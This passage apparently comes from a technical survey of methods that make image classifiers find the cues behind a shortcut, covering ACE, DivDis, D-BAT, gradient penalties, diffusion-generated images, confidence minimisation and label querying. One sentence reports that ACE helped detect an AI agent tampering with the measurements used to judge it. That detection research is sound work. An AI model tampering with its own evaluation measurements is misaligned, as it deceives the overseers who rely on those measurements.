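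Daniels and colleagues chose each method's settings on the completely correlated version of Waterbirds, using validation loss and no target labels, and then reused them on the ordinary version. Lee and colleagues tuned DivDis on the ordinary version with labelled validation images. This difference could matter a great deal, because DivDis is very sensitive to the weights of its two target terms. Daniels and colleagues acknowledge that choosing settings by validation loss is less principled for DivDis than for ACE. The choice of head is unlikely to explain the differing results, because both teams used labels to identify the head that had learned to recognise the birds. Differences in training length, optimiser or implementation may also have contributed.

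The evidence is stronger for D-BAT. Pagliardini and colleagues reported 88.7% average accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds with a disagreement weight of 0.0001. Daniels and colleagues used a weight of 0.15, 1,500 times as large, and got 60.2%. Standard training gave the two teams similar results, 86.0% and 84.7%, so differences in the data or network can't explain most of the drop. The larger weight probably forced the second classifier to disagree with the first on many ordinary birds. Daniels and colleagues knew that much smaller weights had worked before, but they had no principled way to choose one without target labels.

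The comparison is therefore fair for an engineer who must tune each method without labelled target images. It doesn't show that ACE would beat DivDis or D-BAT if the engineer could tune all three with a small labelled set, or that ACE beats methods designed for partial correlations. ACE's worst-group accuracy on ordinary Waterbirds is 70.9%, well below the figures above 91% that *Let Samples Speak* lists for Group DRO and last-layer retraining, both of which use group labels.

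### Remaining limitations

Daniels and colleagues identify sensitivity to the lower bound as one of two fundamental limitations. They suggest estimating the mix rate during training from the model's uncertainty or from a detector of unfamiliar inputs. Such a detector would have to ignore unfamiliar images whose cues don't conflict.

ACE also shares a limitation with DivDis and D-BAT: the heads may disagree because of an irrelevant cue. If 50 bright mugs and 50 dim bowls in the target photographs had a date stamp, two heads that both use brightness could disagree on only those 100 images. They would satisfy a lower bound of 0.1 with no loss, yet they would agree on every dim mug. ACE limits how many images the heads must disagree on but doesn't ensure that they disagree on the right ones. Daniels and colleagues suggest penalizing differences between the network's internal features for source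 and target images, which would make such a cue harder to use, but they haven't tested this with ACE.

On language models, ACE helped detect tampering with the measurements used to judge an AI agent's behaviour, although an existing method did better.

Aligned AI and the US National Institute on Aging helped fund the research. Aligned AI has an interest in the method's success, which makes outside tests more important. Benoit and colleagues' experiments support the diagnosis that earlier methods depend too much on the unlabelled data, but they predate ACE, so they don't test it. As of October 2026, no independent team appears to have published a test of ACE on image classifiers.

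## Choosing or generating the unlabelled images

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE can separate brightness from shape only if some unlabelled photographs have brightness and shape that indicate different labels. An engineer therefore has to decide where to get the unlabelled photographs, and what to do if there are no target images yet.

### What the images must show

Suppose the 1,000 unlabelled photographs show only 500 bright mugs and 500 dim bowls. A second classifier then agrees with the first on every photograph, whether it copies the brightness rule or follows the shape rule. In both cases, D-BAT's agreement loss is 2.35 at 95% confidence, and DivDis's mutual information is 0.69 nats if every label is certain. Neither loss therefore moves training from brightness to shape. Training can reduce either loss only by mislabelling photographs that look just like the source photographs, so the disagreement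 term can only do harm. Collecting more photographs of the same kind wouldn't change this.

Adding 100 dim mugs and 100 bright bowls doesn't change the losses for a copy of the brightness rule. For the shape rule, D-BAT's average loss falls to 1.98 and DivDis's to 0.24, so shape is now the better second rule under both methods.

The unlabelled images don't have to come from the place where the classifier will be used. Pagliardini and colleagues tested D-BAT on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, used for cancer detection. Standard training reached 80.3% accuracy on the test hospital. D-BAT reached 93.1% with unlabelled images from that hospital and 88.8% with unlabelled images from a different one. On images that joined digits to clothing, replacing the unlabelled coats and dresses with other garments lowered D-BAT's accuracy only from 94.8% to 89.0%. The loss was much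 larger for digits joined to vehicles, so how well substitute images work depends on the task.

The unlabelled images also mustn't differ from the source images in some other obvious way, such as a date stamp, because the classifiers could then disagree without learning a second cue. An engineer can check for this by training another network to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are the same size and differ only because some unlabelled images contain new combinations of the cues, the best possible accuracy is $(1+r)/2$, where $r$ is the mix rate. At a mix rate of 0.5 that is 75%, because half the unlabelled images look like source images. An accuracy of 98% would mean that something else, such as the camera, separates the sets. The check is only rough, since the engineer seldom knows the mix rate exactly.

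### How the share of conflicts affects accuracy

Benoit and colleagues measured how much the make-up of the unlabelled set matters. They describe a set by its spurious ratio, the share of images on which the shortcut gives the correct label. With two labels, this is one minus the mix rate. A spurious ratio of 1 means the set contains no conflicts, 0.5 means the shortcut is no better than guessing, and 0 means the shortcut is always wrong.

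They began with points in a square, where a vertical line is the correct boundary and a horizontal line is the shortcut. The first classifier used the shortcut, and the second could be any straight line through the centre. For a version of DivDis that trains one classifier at a time, they proved that the second line makes an angle of

$$\beta(r_s) = \frac{\pi}{2} - \arctan\frac{1-2r_s}{1-r_s}$$

with the horizontal, where $r_s$ is the spurious ratio, between 0 and 0.5. The angle is 45° at a ratio of 0 and 56° at 0.25, and it reaches the correct 90° only at 0.5.

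D-BAT finds the vertical line at a ratio of 0. At 0.5 it returns the horizontal line with its labels reversed, which is wrong on every source point. This happens because the proof assumes that every predicted label is certain, so a single agreement between the two classifiers makes D-BAT's loss infinite, whatever the weight on the source data. Real classifiers are never completely certain, but the team saw the same behaviour in trained ones when the disagreement term had enough weight.

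The next tests used pictures of digits joined to vehicles or clothing. The digit always matched the label in the source data, and the researchers varied how often it matched in the unlabelled images. D-BAT was again most accurate at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. Away from these values, accuracy fell by as much as 30 percentage points. As the ratio approached 1, both methods fell to chance. The pattern remained when the researchers used labelled validation images to choose the best disagreement weight for each ratio, and also when they trained more classifiers.

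The effect was weaker on CelebA, with hair colour as the label and gender as a shortcut that always matched it in the source data. These are average accuracies in per cent:

| Spurious ratio of the unlabelled photographs | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 84.6 | 82.8 | 74.6 |
| DivDis, one classifier at a time | 84.8 | 86.1 | 73.2 |

Each method did best at the ratio the theory predicts, but switching to the other ratio lowered average accuracy by less than two points. Removing all conflicts lowered it by 8 to 13 points. On these faces, having plenty of conflicts in the set mattered far more than having the ideal share. The averages may hide larger differences in worst-group accuracy, which the team didn't report for this test.

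Benoit and colleagues suggest either collecting unlabelled images with a suitable ratio of conflicting to non-conflicting images, or combining several disagreement losses according to an estimate of that ratio. ACE later addressed the same problem with a lower bound on the mix rate. Sometimes the ratio is easy to control without labelling any images. For example, if a photographer tosses a coin before each picture to decide whether to switch on the lamp, about half the photographs will be conflicting. This works only if someone already suspects that the lamp is a shortcut.

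### The images must suit the network

Benoit and colleagues also showed that the best network for a task depends on the unlabelled images.

For this test they used a rule that divided the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into two groups of five, and the task was to predict an image's group. They also chose two other rules for dividing the images, one that a fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. The source data contained only images on which all three rules agreed. In each unlabelled set, one of the two easily learned rules was always wrong, and the other was right half the time. The table gives D-BAT's accuracy in per cent. Guessing would give 50%.

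| Rule that is always wrong on the unlabelled images | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| The one the fully connected network learns easily | 89.2 | 56.7 |
| The one ResNet-18 learns easily | 55.4 | 77.0 |

D-BAT's first classifier learns whichever rule is easy for its network, and its second learns to disagree with that rule. If the first rule is always wrong on the unlabelled images, disagreeing with it gives the correct label. If it is right half the time, disagreeing everywhere is no better than guessing. An engineer who changes the network may therefore need different unlabelled images, even if the source data and the task stay the same. The researchers tested only D-BAT, using rules they built to make the effect large, but they expect DivDis to behave similarly.

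Training more than two classifiers didn't make up for a poorly chosen network. Extra classifiers brought no gain on Waterbirds or Office-Home. On Office-Home, D-BAT scored 62.6% with three, four or five classifiers, while DivDis fell from 54.6% with three to 53.1% with five. One reason is that a few extra classifiers cover almost none of the possible ways to label the target images. A sufficiently flexible network could label $n$ target images in $2^n$ ways without changing its source labels, which is more than $10^{300}$ ways for 1,000 images.

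### Separating classifiers without target images

If no available images show new combinations, it is still possible to train different classifiers on the source images alone. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, do this with input gradients, which measure how much a classifier's top score would change if each input value changed slightly. They train many small classifiers on one shared feature extractor and add this penalty to the usual error:

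$$\lambda \sum_{i \neq j} \sum_k \nabla g_i(h_k) \cdot \nabla g_j(h_k).$$

Here $h_k$ is the list of features for source image $k$, $g_i$ is the top score of classifier $i$, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. The dot product is large when two classifiers respond to the same features in the same way. All the classifiers have to label every source image correctly, but if their gradients differ at those images, their predictions should diverge as the inputs move away from the source data.

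In the two-weight mug classifier, the input gradient is simply the pair of weights. Two copies with a brightness weight of 1.5 and a shape weight of 0.5 have a dot product of 2.5. The table shows two pairs that would incur no penalty:

| Brightness and shape weights | Score of a bright mug | Score of a dim mug |
|---|---|---|
| First pair: (1.67, 0) and (0, 5) | 5 and 5 | −5 and 5 |
| Second pair: (1, 2) and (2, −1) | 5 and 5 | −1 and −7 |

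In the first pair, one classifier uses only brightness and the other uses only shape, so they disagree on the dim mug, as intended. The second pair fits the source data equally well and also has perpendicular gradients, but both of its classifiers label the dim mug a bowl. The penalty makes the classifiers in a pair differ on some inputs, but without target images it doesn't control which ones.

Teney and colleagues tested the method on pictures made of four small images, the same design Lee and colleagues later used for DivDis. For each part of the picture, the table gives the percentage accuracy of the classifier that used it best. Guessing would give 50%.

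| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary classifiers | 99.7 | 50.0 | 51.2 | 50.1 |
| 8 with the penalty | 97.3 | 82.1 | 59.6 | 55.8 |
| 96 with the penalty | 95.8 | 84.7 | 71.7 | 61.7 |

The ordinary classifiers all used only the digit. Eight classifiers with the penalty averaged 73.7% over the four cues, about the same as DivDis with four heads (73.5%), although DivDis also had unlabelled images. Adding classifiers helped here, unlike in Benoit and colleagues' tests, presumably because there were four cues to find.

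The gains were small on natural photographs. In one collection, classifiers had to recognise six activities in settings that differed from those in training, such as climbing on ice instead of rock. The disagreement penalty raised the accuracy of the best of 64 classifiers from 64.9% to 67.1%. Pezeshki and colleagues' penalty on large scores, which isn't designed to produce disagreement, reached 67.0%, so most of this gain may come from milder gradients and not from diversity. The researchers also trained on three of the four picture styles in PACS and tested on the fourth. The best classifier averaged 84.2% with the disagreement penalty and 82.9% without it. They chose the best classifier by its test accuracy, so these figures show what a perfect selection method would achieve.

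The method takes little compute because the classifiers share one extractor and each is tiny compared with it. The team ran all its experiments on a single laptop. However, the shared extractor may already have lost the harder cue.

Another weakness is that two classifiers can have perpendicular gradients and still give every real photograph the same label. When a classifier takes pixels as input, its gradient has one component per pixel, but natural images vary in far fewer ways. The two classifiers may therefore differ only in how they react to changes in isolated pixels that no real photograph would show. The successor method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) learns the directions in which natural images vary and penalises the part of each gradient that lies outside them.

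The conference version of *Predicting is not Understanding* describes the full procedure, which first estimates how many independent directions the images vary in (about 24 for the four-part pictures) and trains that many networks. It then assigns each pixel to the network with the largest gradient at that pixel and trains each network further on its own pixels, filling in the others from random images. Finally, it combines the best networks two at a time, choosing them with labelled validation images from a shifted distribution.

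The method needs unlabelled images to learn how natural images vary, ideally images like those expected in use. For the four-part pictures, the team used the training and test sets together, which covered every combination of the cues. This version therefore still needs target images, though a broad collection of ordinary photographs might be enough for some tasks.

Gradient methods should work best when the cues are in different parts of the image, like the digit and the photograph in a four-part picture. A mug's brightness and outline involve many of the same pixels, so two classifiers could use different cues and still have similar gradients. Benoit and colleagues report that DivDis and D-BAT do much better than gradient methods when the shortcut matches the label on all or nearly all source images.

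### Generating new combinations with a diffusion model

If cues overlap and target images are unavailable, a generator may be able to supply images with the missing combinations of cues. A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images, which lets it turn pure noise into a new image step by step. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Biases with Diverse Ensembles and Diffusion Models*, trained such models only on source images in which every cue matched the label. They used two sets of images, one of 34,998 simple drawings that varied in colour, orientation, size and shape, and one of 1,634 face photographs that varied in ethnicity, gender and age.

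The models nevertheless produced some combinations missing from their training data, such as a heart in a colour that hearts never had. How often they did so depended on how long they had trained. Very early in training, new combinations were common but the images were poor. Later, the images were good and some combinations were still new. Eventually the models reproduced their training data almost perfectly, and new combinations became much rarer. The useful middle stage lasted from about 10 to 100 passes through the data for the drawings, and from about 450 to 800 for the faces.

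The researchers counted the new combinations with a classifier trained on labelled drawings of every combination, but an engineer with only source data couldn't train one. They suggest deciding when to stop training the generator by the ensemble's diversity and its accuracy on held-out source images, which requires training an ensemble on the output of each of several versions of the generator.

They generated about 100,000 images without filtering them, then trained ensembles of 100 ResNet-18 networks to fit the source labels and disagree on the generated images. For comparison, they trained other ensembles to disagree on real images with new combinations. They tried five disagreement losses, including DivDis's mutual information. The table gives the results for whichever loss moved the most networks away from the dominant cue, which was colour for the drawings and ethnicity for the faces.

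| Source data | Images for disagreement | Networks that left the dominant cue | Average accuracy on held-out source images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawings | None | 0 of 100 | 100% |
| Drawings | Real | 16 of 100 | 72.9% |
| Drawings | Generated | 11 of 100 | 78.6% |
| Faces | None | 0 of 100 | 92.0% |
| Faces | Real | 38 of 100 | 84.7% |
| Faces | Generated | 23 of 100 | 81.6% |

Scimeca and colleagues conclude that generated images work about as well as real ones, because the ensembles' diversity scores were almost always within 5% of each other. But generated images did worse on faces, where they moved 23 networks away from the dominant cue, compared with 38 for real images. Most networks kept using the dominant cue in every case, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary images was large.

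Some of the networks that moved away from the dominant cue may not have learned another cue well. The team assigned each network to the cue on which its accuracy was highest, however low that accuracy was. In an earlier workshop paper, *Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (2023), one loss, applied to generated images, moved 46% of the face networks away from ethnicity. Their average accuracy on held-out source faces was only 58.8%, where guessing gives 50%.

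Averaging an ensemble's predictions also gives poor warnings if few of its networks change cue. Suppose 89 networks use brightness, 11 use shape, and each is 95% confident in its prediction. For a dim mug, their average is an 85% probability of "bowl", which looks like an ordinary confident prediction.

The whole study involved training about 16,000 classifiers and 31 diffusion models. A single application would need far fewer, but it would still need a generator, a search for the right stopping point and an ensemble. Generated images may also carry faint traces of how they were made, and the networks could disagree by detecting those traces.

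These generators were small and trained only on the source data. A large pretrained image generator could probably produce a dim mug from a text prompt, but someone would first have to realise that brightness was the shortcut.

### Disagreeing on difficult source images

A large source collection may already contain images that can replace the target data. The engineer trains an ordinary classifier, finds the source images on which it has the highest error, and trains more classifiers to disagree on those images. This requires no new photographs and little extra computation.

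It can reveal the shortcut only if the source photographs include exceptions, such as dim mugs or bright bowls, which would be at the top of the list. But these photographs have labels, so the engineer could instead give them more weight in training, as JTT does. Making the classifiers disagree on them would force at least one classifier to get each photograph wrong.

Under complete correlation, the most difficult photographs are mugs in slightly weak light and objects too blurred to recognise. The brightness rule and the shape rule agree on the first kind, and neither cue determines the label of the second. Classifiers trained to disagree on such images would learn to flag unclear inputs, but they might all still give a sharp photograph of a dim mug the same wrong label. For one small demonstration, Pagliardini and colleagues generated the unlabelled points by adversarial perturbation, which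 changes an input slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. This revealed a second boundary between points on a plane, but such a small change doesn't turn a photograph of a bright mug into a photograph of a dim one.

### Which option to choose

Images from the place where the classifier will be used are normally the best starting point. A hospital, for example, could save its scans for a few weeks before anyone relies on the classifier. These scans show the cues in the combinations that occur there, including cues that nobody has thought of. If conflicts are probably rare, ACE is a better choice than DivDis or D-BAT, provided the hospital can put a rough lower bound on the mix rate. Scans from another hospital are the next best choice if the shortcut is likely to fail there too and the two sets don't differ in some more obvious way.

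Without such images, the gradient penalty needs little enough compute to try first, especially when the likely cues appear in different parts of the image. Diffusion models suit overlapping cues better, but the evidence comes from two small datasets, and the loss of accuracy on ordinary images may be unacceptable. If the source data contain labelled exceptions, much stronger evidence supports the methods that give them extra weight than supports either of these.

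The number of classifiers also affects how many labels the engineer will need later. DivDis and D-BAT usually produce two candidates, while the other methods may produce dozens. With 16 labelled conflicting images, a classifier that guesses between two labels has a 3.8% chance of getting at least 12 right. Among 100 such classifiers, about four would do so on average, and the engineer could easily mistake one of them for the classifier that learned the intended cue.

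## Lowering confidence, abstaining and asking for labels

Classifiers that follow different explanations produce several predictions for each image, but a user needs a single answer or warning. When the predictions conflict, the system can report lower confidence, abstain, or ask for labels that show which explanation is right.

### Turning several predictions into one warning

Suppose ten classifiers fit the source photographs of mugs and bowls, nine of them by using brightness and one by using shape. For a dim mug, each brightness classifier gives "bowl" a probability of 0.95, while the shape classifier gives it 0.05. Their average is

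$$\frac{9 \times 0.95 + 0.05}{10} = 0.86,$$

so the system labels the mug a bowl with a confidence that would worry few users. Averaging treats the classifiers as voters, but nine of them use brightness only because it is easy to learn, which is no evidence that it is the right cue.

Other rules keep the minority prediction visible. One uses the range, which is the highest probability that any classifier gives the chosen label minus the lowest. The system can also use the lowest probability as its confidence, or report the set of all labels to which at least one classifier gives a probability of, say, 0.3 or more.

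| Image | Probability of "bowl" | Average | Range | Lowest | Set of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim mug | Nine at 0.95, one at 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.05 | Bowl, mug |
| Slightly blurred bowl in fairly dim light | Ten at 0.86 | 0.86 | 0 | 0.86 | Bowl |
| Very blurred object in medium light | Ten at 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | Bowl, mug |

The average is the same for the dim mug and the slightly blurred bowl. The range flags the dim mug but not the very blurred object. The lowest probability and the set of labels both flag these two images. The set is more useful when there are many possible labels, because a user who learns that an object is a kettle or a teapot has ruled out everything else. To tell whether a flagged image needs a label or a better photograph, the system can also check the range, or split the ensemble's entropy into disagreement and individual uncertainty.

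Averaging does little harm when each explanation has exactly one classifier, as DivDis and D-BAT aim for with two classifiers. Probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 average to 0.5, which clearly warns that the input is ambiguous. In larger ensembles where most members share a cue, averaging can hide the disagreement of the few that don't.

Using the lowest probability has the opposite weakness, because one bad classifier can trigger a warning. If each classifier independently mislabels 3% of ordinary images, a set of two will make at least one error on about 6% of images, and a set of ten on about 26%. Removing classifiers with low accuracy on held-out source images reduces these false alarms. Using the second-lowest probability would too, but in the example it would ignore the only classifier that uses shape.

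Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, propose a score for any number of labels. For each label $c$, it takes the highest probability that any classifier $m$ gives it, and adds these up:

$$\sum_c \max_m p_m(c).$$

Their formula also divides by the number of labels, which doesn't change how images rank. If each classifier gives one label a probability of 1, the score is the number of different labels they predict. The dim mug scores 0.95 + 0.95 = 1.90, and the other two images in the table score 1. With two labels, the score equals one plus the range, so it too misses images for which every classifier gives the labels roughly equal probabilities.

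### Thresholds and coverage

Suppose the system abstains whenever the lowest probability falls below a threshold. The target set has 1,000 images, of which 100 are conflicting. Without a warning, the system follows the brightness rule and gets all 100 wrong, an error rate of 10%. If the threshold flags 80 of the conflicting images and wrongly flags 45 of the other 900, the system abstains on 125 images and answers 875, a coverage of 87.5%. It makes 20 errors in those 875 answers, an error rate of 2.3%. Abstaining on 125 images at random would have left the error rate at 10%.

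This calculation assumes that the classifier mislabels only conflicting images. If it also mislabelled 3% of the 855 ordinary images it answers, it would make about 26 more errors, and its error rate would be 5.2%.

A lower threshold increases coverage and lets more errors through. These invented figures show the trade-off:

| Threshold | Conflicts caught | Others flagged | Coverage | Errors | Error rate |
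|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100 | 10% |
| Low | 50 | 9 | 94.1% | 50 | 5.3% |
| Medium | 80 | 45 | 87.5% | 20 | 2.3% |
| High | 95 | 180 | 72.5% | 5 | 0.7% |

Plotting the error rate against coverage for every possible threshold gives a curve on which different warning rules can be compared. A perfect rule would have no errors up to 90% coverage, after which the curve would climb to 10%. A rule that can't tell conflicting images from ordinary ones has a flat curve at 10%. Some papers plot accuracy instead of error and report the area under the curve, which would be 99.5% for the perfect rule here and 90% for the useless one. (This is not the AUC of a medical classifier, which measures how well it ranks patients.)

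The best point on the curve depends on how much worse an error is than an abstention, which may require a person to look at the image. In the table, moving from the medium threshold to the high one avoids 15 errors but adds 150 abstentions, so it is worthwhile only if an error is more than ten times as bad as an abstention. Moving from low to medium avoids 30 errors and adds 66 abstentions, so it is worthwhile if an error is more than 2.2 times as bad.

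Engineers often choose a threshold by the accuracy it gives on held-out source images. This fails under complete correlation, because the brightness rule is already right on all of those images, so any threshold looks safe. Engineers can still use the images to limit false alarms. For example, a threshold that flags 5% of held-out source images should flag about 45 of the 900 ordinary target images, if these resemble the source data. To measure how many conflicts the threshold catches, they need labelled conflicts.

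### D-BAT's experiments on uncertainty

Pagliardini and colleagues tested whether training with D-BAT makes an ensemble less confident on unfamiliar images. In one experiment, pairs of small networks learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones, using the digits 2 to 9 as the unlabelled images. The researchers then combined a zero and a one pixel by pixel:

$$t \times \text{one} + (1-t) \times \text{zero}.$$

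The image is the original zero at $t = 0$, the original one at $t = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. Extending $t$ down to −1 and up to 2 exaggerates one digit and subtracts the other, producing images unlike either. A good ensemble should be certain at $t = 0$ and $t = 1$ and uncertain elsewhere.

All the ensembles were about 99% accurate on ordinary test digits. Averaged over 20 runs, ordinary ensembles were uncertain only near the boundary between zeros and ones, while D-BAT ensembles were also uncertain far from it. But the D-BAT runs differed a lot from one another at those distant points. The researchers explain that the uncertainty there is a by-product of diversity, which two networks can achieve in many ways, and that D-BAT doesn't train for it. An engineer who trains a single ensemble therefore can't count on getting the average result.

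The other experiment used ensembles of four ResNet-18 networks, trained on five of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. D-BAT used pictures from the other five classes as its unlabelled images. The researchers then showed the ensembles pictures from CIFAR-100, which has different classes, and recorded the probability each ensemble gave its chosen label. They compared D-BAT with an ordinary ensemble and with MC-Dropout, which gets varied predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units.

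The ordinary ensemble and MC-Dropout gave a large share of the unfamiliar pictures a confidence above 0.9, whereas most of D-BAT's confidences were below 0.7. On the familiar classes, D-BAT was nearly as accurate as the ordinary ensemble, at 91.2% compared with 92%, and MC-Dropout reached 90.4%. But the published histograms cover only unfamiliar pictures, so they don't show how many familiar ones a threshold of 0.7 would reject.

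Both experiments support D-BAT as a detector of unfamiliar images, at least when its unlabelled images are also unfamiliar, but neither tests it on conflicting inputs. The networks had no label for the unlabelled digits and CIFAR-10 classes, so they could learn to disagree about unfamiliar objects without learning a second cue for the familiar ones.

### Training one classifier to be unsure

If the aim is only to lower confidence on certain images, it may not be necessary to train several classifiers. Choi, Tajwar and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Prediction via Data-Driven Confidence Minimization*, train a single classifier on the source labels and then fine-tune it with a penalty for being confident on a second set of images, the uncertainty set. The total loss is

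$$L_S + \lambda L_U,$$

where $L_S$ is the cross-entropy on labelled images. $L_U$ is also a cross-entropy, but it compares the predictions on the uncertainty set with equal probabilities for every label. They found that $\lambda = 0.5$ worked well.

When the uncertainty set consists of unlabelled target images, it also contains ordinary images, on which the classifier should stay confident. Including them does little harm because training on the source labels counteracts the penalty. In the mug example, bright mugs appear in both the source data and the uncertainty set, so the labels raise the classifier's confidence on them while the penalty lowers it. Dim mugs appear only in the uncertainty set, where no labels offset the penalty.

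With a mix rate of 0.1 and $\lambda = 0.5$, the two-weight classifier has its lowest loss at a brightness weight of about 0.28 and a shape weight of about 0.85. A bright mug then scores 1.69, which gives "mug" a probability of 0.84. For a dim mug, the two cues cancel, so the score is 0 and the probability is 0.5. A confidence threshold of 0.7 would therefore flag exactly the images whose brightness and shape conflict.

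This is simpler than training classifiers to disagree, but provides less information. A score of 0 could mean either that the cues conflict or that the picture is too blurred to use, and there is no separate shape classifier to select once labels arrive. The date-stamp loophole also remains, since the classifier can keep the penalty low by lowering its confidence whenever it detects a stamp.

Choi and colleagues used unlabelled target images only to detect unfamiliar objects. For ordinary classification under a distribution shift, they used the held-out source images that the classifier got wrong as the uncertainty set. This can work on the original Waterbirds, where some of those mistakes are birds on mismatched backgrounds. If every source bird appeared on its matching background, the held-out mistakes would include no such images.

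They compared the method with softmax confidence, with ordinary fine-tuning on the held-out images, and with an ensemble of five networks. Each system answered the 90% of shifted images on which it was most confident. The table gives its accuracy on those, in per cent:

| Shifted images | Softmax confidence | Fine-tuning | Ensemble of five | Confidence minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures | 59.6 | 61.9 | 61.8 | 64.1 |
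| Waterbirds, balanced backgrounds | 88.2 | 89.0 | 88.4 | 89.5 |
| Tumour images from new hospitals | 70.4 | 75.4 | 74.0 | 82.5 |
| Satellite images from later years | 55.2 | 56.0 | 58.6 | 56.2 |

Confidence minimisation beat the ensemble on three of the four datasets with a fifth of the computation. The tumour results need some caution because the printed figure is slightly higher than the maximum possible. The softmax classifier was right on 63.1% of these images before abstaining, so dropping a tenth of them could raise its accuracy to 70.1% at most.

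On Waterbirds, the one dataset with a planned shortcut, most of the gain Choi and colleagues got from confidence minimisation came from more accurate predictions rather than better detection of mistakes. Before abstaining, confidence minimisation was 86.5% accurate and the softmax classifier 84.3%. Going by these results, rejecting the least confident tenth of predictions removed about 30% of the mistakes with confidence minimisation, no better than the figure of about 32% with softmax.

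Choi and colleagues compared confidence minimisation with ERD, a disagreement method, on detecting unfamiliar objects. ERD is an ensemble that also trains on unlabelled target images, and it needs about three times the computation. The researchers trained classifiers on half the classes of CIFAR-10 and tested whether the classifiers could detect the other half. With thresholds that caught 95% of the unfamiliar pictures, confidence minimisation also flagged 66.0% of the ordinary ones, ERD 72.5% and plain softmax confidence 78.6%. None would be usable, since each rejects most ordinary pictures.

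On CIFAR-100, split the same way, confidence minimisation again produced fewer false alarms than ERD (67.3% vs. 75.4%) but only slightly fewer than softmax confidence (68.8%). It also lowered accuracy on the ordinary pictures from 78.3% to 71.8%.

### Disagreement on ImageNet

Rubinstein and colleagues tested disagreement on a much larger scale, using the hardest ImageNet training images instead of target images. To save computation, their method compares one random pair of classifiers at each step and trains only the last two layers of a large pretrained vision transformer.

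They counted how many different labels five classifiers gave each image. On slightly corrupted ImageNet pictures, the average was 1.09 for an ordinary ensemble and 1.04 for one trained with D-BAT's loss, so the classifiers in both nearly always agreed. With the new method the average was 5.00, so all five gave different labels to practically every picture. The D-BAT result isn't a fair test of the original method, because the classifiers here shared frozen early layers and trained at the same time, while the original trains complete networks one after another.

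The classifiers that averaged 5.00 labels on corrupted pictures also averaged 5.00 on ordinary ones, so a system that abstained whenever they disagreed would never answer. The score described above still rose with corruption, averaging 3.98 on ordinary pictures, 4.16 on slightly corrupted ones and 4.46 on heavily corrupted ones. Another ensemble was more useful for detecting unfamiliar objects. It averaged 1.36 labels on ordinary pictures and more than four on two collections of objects outside ImageNet's classes.

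Rubinstein and colleagues report that their score detected unfamiliar images better than many existing methods. But the figures above come from the ensembles that did best on those same test collections, and someone without such images couldn't have picked them. Like D-BAT's experiments, theirs used unfamiliar and corrupted images, so it remains unclear whether the method would flag a sharp photograph with conflicting cues.

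### Choosing between the explanations

Abstaining on every conflict may leave too many images unclassified, and a few labels can often show which explanation is right. Theory supports requesting those labels for the images where the system abstains. *The Relationship Between Agnostic Selective Classification Active Learning and the Disagreement Coefficient* (2017) analyses systems that answer only when they can match the best available rule. Any such system can also choose which labels to request, by asking for one whenever it abstains and using its own answer otherwise. The paper also warns that rules based on disagreement are "defensive" and reject more inputs.

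In the mug example, 80 of the 125 flagged images are conflicting, so labeling three flagged images at random gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one conflict. If the engineer chose at random from all 1,000 images instead, the chance that $n$ labels include a conflict would be $1 - 0.9^n$, and reaching 95% would take 29 labels. Choosing from all images would take 5 labels at a mix rate of 0.5 and 299 at a mix rate of 0.01.

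A single conflict identifies the right head only if both heads follow their rules perfectly and the label is correct. At a mix rate of 0.1, the engineer would need 61 random labels to see at least three conflicts, enough for a majority vote to identify the right head despite one mistake.

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to choose a DivDis head. The default, active querying, ranks the target images by how much the heads' predictions differ,

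$$\sum_{i \neq j} |f_i(x) - f_j(x)|,$$

and asks for labels for the images at the top. The system then keeps the head that is right most often. Random querying instead labels a random sample of target images. It needs more labels, but people can provide them before training, because the choice of images doesn't depend on the heads.

The third way requires no target labels. A person looks at heat maps of source images and keeps the head that uses the right part of the picture. For the pictures that pair a digit with a vehicle, the maps for one source image were enough. If the dataset marks the position of each object, a program could compare the maps with those positions instead. This would not separate brightness from shape, since brightness has no location.

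On the same pictures, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying worked with 32. Half the target pictures were conflicting, so five random labels would very likely include a conflict. Random querying probably needed more than five because the vehicle head was only about 75% accurate, so a few labels could easily favour the wrong head by chance.

Active querying is also part of the reason DivDis did better with four target labels than standard training and last-layer retraining did with 128. But Lee and colleagues found that DivDis needed far fewer labels than those two methods even when it queried at random. This is mainly because DivDis uses the labels to choose between two classifiers it has already trained, while the other methods must use them to learn what a bird looks like without its usual background.

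Lee and colleagues also give a number of random labels that is always enough. To pick the best of $N$ heads with probability $1-\delta$, it takes

$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error between the best head and the second best. For the mug classifier at a mix rate of 0.1, the brightness head has 10% error and the shape head none, so $\Delta$ is 0.1. With two heads and 95% certainty, the formula gives 877 labels. The true number is only 29, because the formula allows for heads that make mistakes anywhere. It is more useful for showing what matters. Halving $\Delta$ quadruples the number of labels, whereas going from 2 heads to 100 less than doubles it.

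Active querying has a weakness that these experiments don't test. The images with the most disagreement may all be of one kind. If all 16 are dim mugs, a head that labels every target image "mug" gets a perfect score on them. The engineer can avoid this by choosing some images that the first head labels "mug" and the second "bowl", and some with the opposite labels. Blurred images may also rank near the top, so the labeller should be able to skip them.

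### When the warning should stay

Choosing a head makes sense only if one of the heads has learned a rule that is right on both the source and target data. Pagliardini and colleagues assume such a rule exists when they derive D-BAT, but labels for conflicting images can show that none of the trained heads follows it.

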